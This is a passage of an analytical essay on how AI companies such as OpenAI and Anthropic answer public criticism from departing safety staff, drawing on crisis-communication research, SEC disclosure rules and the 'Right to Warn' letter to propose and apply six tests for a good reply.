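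One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

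As the other step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and suggested that a law should require 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters soon estimated how much time these steps would gain. Eli Lifland published estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Gould and Bostock (2026) separately calculated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

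| Step | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

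The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers maintain them as AI improves, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The delays are short because research continues in the meantime. During a waiting period, for example, staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. Still, all of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

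Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could help a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have been about to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but embedded evaluators might be able to.

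Even a much longer delay would not have satisfied some critics. Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when only stopping is safe. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the numbers showed he should have said 85 instead of 50. Like Sanders, these critics disagree with Amodei mainly about the remedy.

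### Robinson and the case against trial and error

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in early October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a 3 October essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

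Robinson's charge is close to Leike's complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He made the charge more than two years after Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to doing "a lot more". As lead author of the launch reports, Robinson was well placed to know how much care went into a launch.

Robinson went further than Leike by explaining what was wrong with the company's method. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI works by "trial and error", which the company calls iterative deployment. It looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". If he is right on both points, OpenAI will eventually have a failure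 too big to treat as a lesson. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

In their joint statement of 2024, Altman and Brockman defended something like the method Robinson attacked. They wrote that nobody can foresee every scenario, so OpenAI needs a "very tight feedback loop". Their argument has some merit. Engineers understand reactors well enough to list most of the ways one can fail and design against them in advance, but AI developers can't yet do the same for their systems. If Marks is right that developers can only nudge their models towards better behaviour, it isn't clear what a nuclear-style rulebook for AI would contain. But Robinson could reply that developers should go slower with a system if they don't know how it will fail.

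The Hugging Face breach, which Robinson also cited, supports him on one point, because it happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. The joint statement had promised only that OpenAI would delay releases if it had not reached its "safety bar for releases", and such a bar does not prevent a model from causing damage before release.

OpenAI answered Robinson within about a day. According to paraphrases in The News International and Bot Mutiny, it said that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Both attribute the reply to the company, not to Altman or another executive. Altman himself had thanked Leike, a more senior figure, and made a partial concession. As reported, the reply to Robinson conceded nothing and gave no new commitment or date. However, The News International notes that OpenAI was pausing training at the time, so the company may have been acting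 more cautiously than its answer suggests.

The reply also does not address Robinson's argument. He had written that OpenAI improves its safeguards after something goes wrong, and a company that does this could truthfully say that its safeguards keep getting stronger.

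## What a good public answer would contain

Judging OpenAI's answer to Robinson, or any of the earlier replies, requires a standard, preferably one that doesn't come from OpenAI's critics. Researchers have long studied how organisations respond to accusations, and US law specifies what a listed company must disclose when certain people leave after a disagreement.

### What research on accusations recommends

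The communication scholar William Benoit starts from the idea that an accusation hurts a company only if the audience believes that the company is responsible and that what it did was offensive. In *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (1997), he sorts the possible replies into five types.

| Type | What the company does | Benoit's example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the charge or blames someone else | Coca-Cola denied charging other customers more in order to subsidise McDonald's |
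| Evading responsibility | Pleads provocation, ignorance, accident or good intentions | Sears called its car repair mistakes "inadvertent" |
| Reducing offensiveness | Praises its own record, plays down the harm, attacks the accuser or compensates the victims, among other tactics | Exxon said it had acted "swiftly and competently" after the Valdez oil spill |
| Corrective action | Promises to repair the damage or prevent a repeat | AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability after a telephone breakdown |
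| Apology | Admits fault and asks for forgiveness | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone affected |

By this scheme, the joint statement counts mostly as reducing offensiveness, since Altman and Brockman spent much of it on OpenAI's good record. The short post contains a little corrective action ("we are committed to doing it"). On the exit contracts, Altman pleaded ignorance, apologized and gave a plan to fix the problem.

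Benoit thinks a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, both because it's the right thing to do and because a false denial does more damage once the truth comes out. He also recommends announcing plans to correct the problem. But he thinks a company doesn't always have to answer the charges and can instead try to redefine them or draw attention to something else. Altman and Brockman did roughly this when they responded to Leike's "questions" with an account of their "overall strategy".

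Timothy Coombs, another communication scholar, argues that the right reply depends on how much responsibility people assign to the company. They assign little when the company is itself a victim, for example of a false rumour, which Coombs recommends denying. They assign more when it has had an accident, for which he recommends excuses, and most when it could have prevented the harm, for which he recommends an apology and compensation. Leike's charges are close to this last case, because OpenAI's leaders set the compute budgets and launch dates.

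The evidence that the choice of reply matters is fairly weak. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies of Coombs's theory. The correlation between responsibility and reputation was −0.54, so companies that people blamed more had clearly worse reputations. For response strategy, the correlation with reputation was only 0.23. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in reputation associated with each factor, about 29% for responsibility and 5% for the reply. If this carries over to AI companies, Altman would have gained much more by showing that OpenAI had kept its compute pledge than by wording his reply better.

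Dardis and Haigh (2009), in *Prescribing versus describing*, compared all five of Benoit's types by giving consumers different company messages about the same harmful product. Reducing offensiveness consistently did more for the company's reputation than the other four, including corrective action and apology. This suggests that a reply like the joint statement could work well as public relations, although consumers judging a faulty product are not much like AI researchers judging a colleague's resignation.

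These studies measure what an audience thinks of a company, which can differ from what the company did. Benoit writes that "perceptions are more important than reality". Someone who wants to know whether Leike's team got its compute needs a standard based more on facts.

### What the law requires when a director or auditor leaves

Listed companies in the United States report important events publicly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, on Form 8-K. The usual deadline is four business days, according to Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025).

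One of those events is a director resigning, or refusing to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices". Item 5.02(a) of the SEC's *Form 8-K*, as worded in 2004, applies if an executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company must then:

1. give the date of the resignation and name any board committees the director sat on;
2. briefly describe the disagreement that it believes caused the resignation, wholly or partly;
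3. file a copy of anything the director wrote to it about the circumstances;
4. show the director its account by the day it files, and give the director the chance to write a letter saying whether the account is right and, if not, what is wrong with it;
5. file that letter within two business days of receiving it.

The public can therefore read both versions. In 2005 Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, had to file a resigning director's four-page letter about problems he had seen on its board, according to *Director Resignations* (2005), a blog post for corporate lawyers. SEC staff also read "disagreement" broadly, citing a 2007 order about Hewlett-Packard to say that it covers a dispute over a policy on leaks and the board's decision to ask a director to resign.

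A weakness of the rule is that the company decides whether there was a disagreement. *Director Resignations* notes that most filings about a departing director report none. A director who wants a quiet exit can also choose to write nothing.

The rules are stricter for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's financial statements. When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, Item 4.01 of the 8-K requires the company to disclose the information listed in Item 304 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in the SEC's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information*. The company must say which happened, and whether it had any important disagreement with the auditor during the last two financial years or since. A disagreement is important if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if it had remained unsettled. The company must describe each one, even if it was settled, and "merely a difference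 of opinion" counts as a disagreement.

Item 304 also requires the company to state whether its board or audit committee discussed the disagreement with the auditor. The company must say whether it has allowed the old auditor to answer the new one's questions fully, and explain any limits. It must also disclose some warnings even if nobody disagreed about them, such as the auditor's warning that the auditor can no longer rely on what managers say.

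Then the company must ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees with this account. The company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it, and should do so within ten business days of its own report. If the auditor declines to write one, SEC staff say the company should disclose that too.

None of these disclosure rules would have covered Leike. OpenAI was a private company, and *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 8-K* explains that only "reporting" companies file the form. Leike was also an employee, not a director or an outside auditor.

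If OpenAI's shares had been publicly listed, it would have had to disclose little more about Leike's resignation. When a president or finance chief resigns, Item 5.02(b) of the SEC's Form 8-K requires the company to disclose only the fact and the date. SEC staff guidance (2017) applies the same item to "named executive officers", the executives whose pay the company has to publish. OpenAI would have had to report the fact and date of Leike's resignation if he had been one of them, and nothing otherwise. Anthropic's planned share sale would likewise not change what it has to disclose about a researcher such as Coxon.

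Robinson's old job was the closest to an auditor's, because he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's launches. If an auditor left a listed company after a comparable dispute over its accounts, the company would have to describe the dispute publicly, but OpenAI could answer Robinson with a general assurance.

### What AI companies' own staff asked for

On 4 June 2024, eighteen days after Leike's thread, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

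- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money that people have already earned.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

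The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous route first, once an adequate one exists.

The letter is about employees' freedom and doesn't discuss how leaders should reply to them, but a leader's reply is worth much less if a contract stops the critic from correcting it. William Saunders, who signed the letter, had resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024. thezvi reports that he answered "no comment" when people asked him why.

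### Six tests

These sources suggest six tests for a public answer to a critical resignation. The SEC's rules and Benoit's advice were not written for this situation, so even the tests that borrow from them involve some inference. Tests marked "inferred" have no direct model in the sources.

1. Answer each charge. Item 304 makes a company describe each disagreement with its auditor.
2. Say which facts the company accepts and which it disputes. The SEC's rules seek this from the departing director or auditor. Asking the company to do it as well is inferred.
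3. Give figures if the charge is about resources (inferred).
4. Make a checkable commitment, meaning a promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company kept it. Benoit recommends announcing a plan to correct the problem. Requiring a date and the name of the person responsible is inferred.
5. Leave the critic free to reply. The Right to Warn letter asks for this, and both SEC rules make room for the other side's letter.
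6. Report back later on what the company did (inferred). Benoit does warn that a promise can backfire if the company's actions don't match it.

### A model answer on compute

The following answer would pass all six tests on Leike's charge that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Its figures and events are all invented, except the terms of the 2023 pledge and the closure of the team.

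> Jan is right that his team was sometimes short of compute. In July 2023 we pledged 20% of the compute we had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten and a half months later, the team has received 6% of the pledged total, compared with 22% at an even pace. Since November we have turned down 14 of the team's 23 requests for extra compute, usually because a product needed it. We disagree that this stopped the team's main experiments. It delayed two, and we cancelled none. We have closed the team, but the pledge stands, and the compute will go to the researchers continuing its work. By 30 November we will have provided 35% of the total, which is an even pace. [Name], our head of research, is responsible for this and will publish the figure that day, whether or not we have reached 35%. We showed Jan this post in advance. No agreement with us prevents him from disputing it, and we will link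 to any reply he writes.

This answer takes about 170 words, far fewer than the joint statement. It would have been embarrassing to publish because it admits that OpenAI had fallen well behind. But it settles how to count the pledge, and it disputes part of the charge in a way that former team members could check against their memories.

### How the real replies score

In this table, "partly" means the reply meets the test for some of the charges, or leaves out a detail the test requires. "n/a" means the charge was not about resources.

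| Reply | Each charge | Facts accepted or disputed | Figures | Checkable commitment | Critic free to reply | Reported back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short post, to Leike | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Joint statement, to Leike | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Altman's exit-contract apology | Partly | Yes | n/a | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Amodei's September essay, after Coxon | Partly | Partly | n/a | Yes | Probably | Yes |
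| OpenAI's reply to Robinson, as reported | No | No | No | No | Probably | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. The two replies to Leike fail on the critic's freedom to speak because OpenAI's old exit contracts were still in force, though Leike did speak. A generous reader could also count the Safety and Security Committee's September 2024 update as reporting back on the joint statement, but Altman and Brockman had not promised to report back.

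Altman's apology does well because he said what was wrong with the contracts and what he would change, and the company wrote to former staff with a better offer five days later. But he gave no date for the changes, and at first people had to contact him individually to be released from an old agreement. He gets a "yes" for facts even though leaked documents later cast doubt on his claim not to have known about the clause. That claim was definite enough to check against the documents, while the joint statement contains few claims that a document could contradict.

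Amodei's two "yes" entries are for his promise about outside evaluators and his second essay. He had one advantage over Altman, since he could agree with much of what his critic believed. Coxon's freedom to reply is marked only "probably" because it is inferred from the fact that he and two serving colleagues spoke openly. Altman's support for Amodei's plan has no row because it was not a reply to Coxon.

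OpenAI's reply to Robinson is known only from paraphrases, so the full text may deserve a higher score. The reply fails on figures because Robinson complained partly about time, which counts as a resource. OpenAI could have said how many days its safety staff had to test each of the 12 models whose reports he led.

### Objections

Privacy is a good reason for a company not to discuss why it thinks an employee was difficult or bad at the job. The tests don't require it to, because they concern the company's own conduct, such as what it promised and how much it delivered. The SEC's rule on directors similarly concerns a disagreement rather than a person's performance. The company's conduct and the employee's performance are harder to separate if the company believes the team failed because its leader managed it badly, but it could still publish what resources the team received without discussing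 how it was managed.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a competitor would like to know how much compute OpenAI has. The Right to Warn letter makes an exception for them. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that would help another organisation replicate them and so reduce the company's competitive advantage. He says confidential information also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that bring no competitive advantage. By that definition, the share of pledged compute that a team has received is confidential but not a trade secret, and the model answer doesn't reveal OpenAI's total compute.

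A company's lawyers may object that any admission could end up in court. Benoit concedes that an apology might invite lawsuits, and says a company must decide whether its image or avoiding litigation matters more. This risk is real and may explain some of the vagueness in the joint statement. But vague or defensive replies don't protect a company from legal trouble either. Markov, for example, cited Altman's claim of ignorance against him in a court declaration.

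A leader may also think the critic is wrong. Such a leader can reject every charge and still pass the tests by identifying the false claims and giving the correct facts. Benoit's examples include successful denials. When someone poisoned Tylenol capsules, the makers showed that they were not to blame, and they introduced tamper-resistant packaging anyway. If Altman thought the Superalignment team's research was a dead end, as some outsiders did, he could have said so and explained what OpenAI would fund instead. Leike could then have answered him, and outsiders would have learned what the two men disagreed about.

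The hardest objection to answer is that leaders might learn to write replies that pass the tests without changing anything else. Crisis communication research has had a similar problem. *Reputation Repair at the Expense of Providing Instructing and Adjusting Information* (Kim, Avery and Lariscy, 2011) analysed 51 articles and found that the field concentrated on repairing reputations, at the expense, as its title suggests, of information that helps people protect themselves and cope. *From Messaging to Behavioral Strategy* (2022) also criticises the emphasis on what organisations say over how they treat the people affected.

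A promise to report a figure by a certain date gives some protection, because the company then has to publish the figure, miss the date or change the promise. Changing the promise is the easiest to get away with. When Altman widened the compute pledge to cover all of OpenAI's safety work, the percentage stayed the same, so a reader who remembered only the number could have thought OpenAI was keeping its promise. To catch such a change, someone outside the company has to keep the original wording and compare it with the new one.
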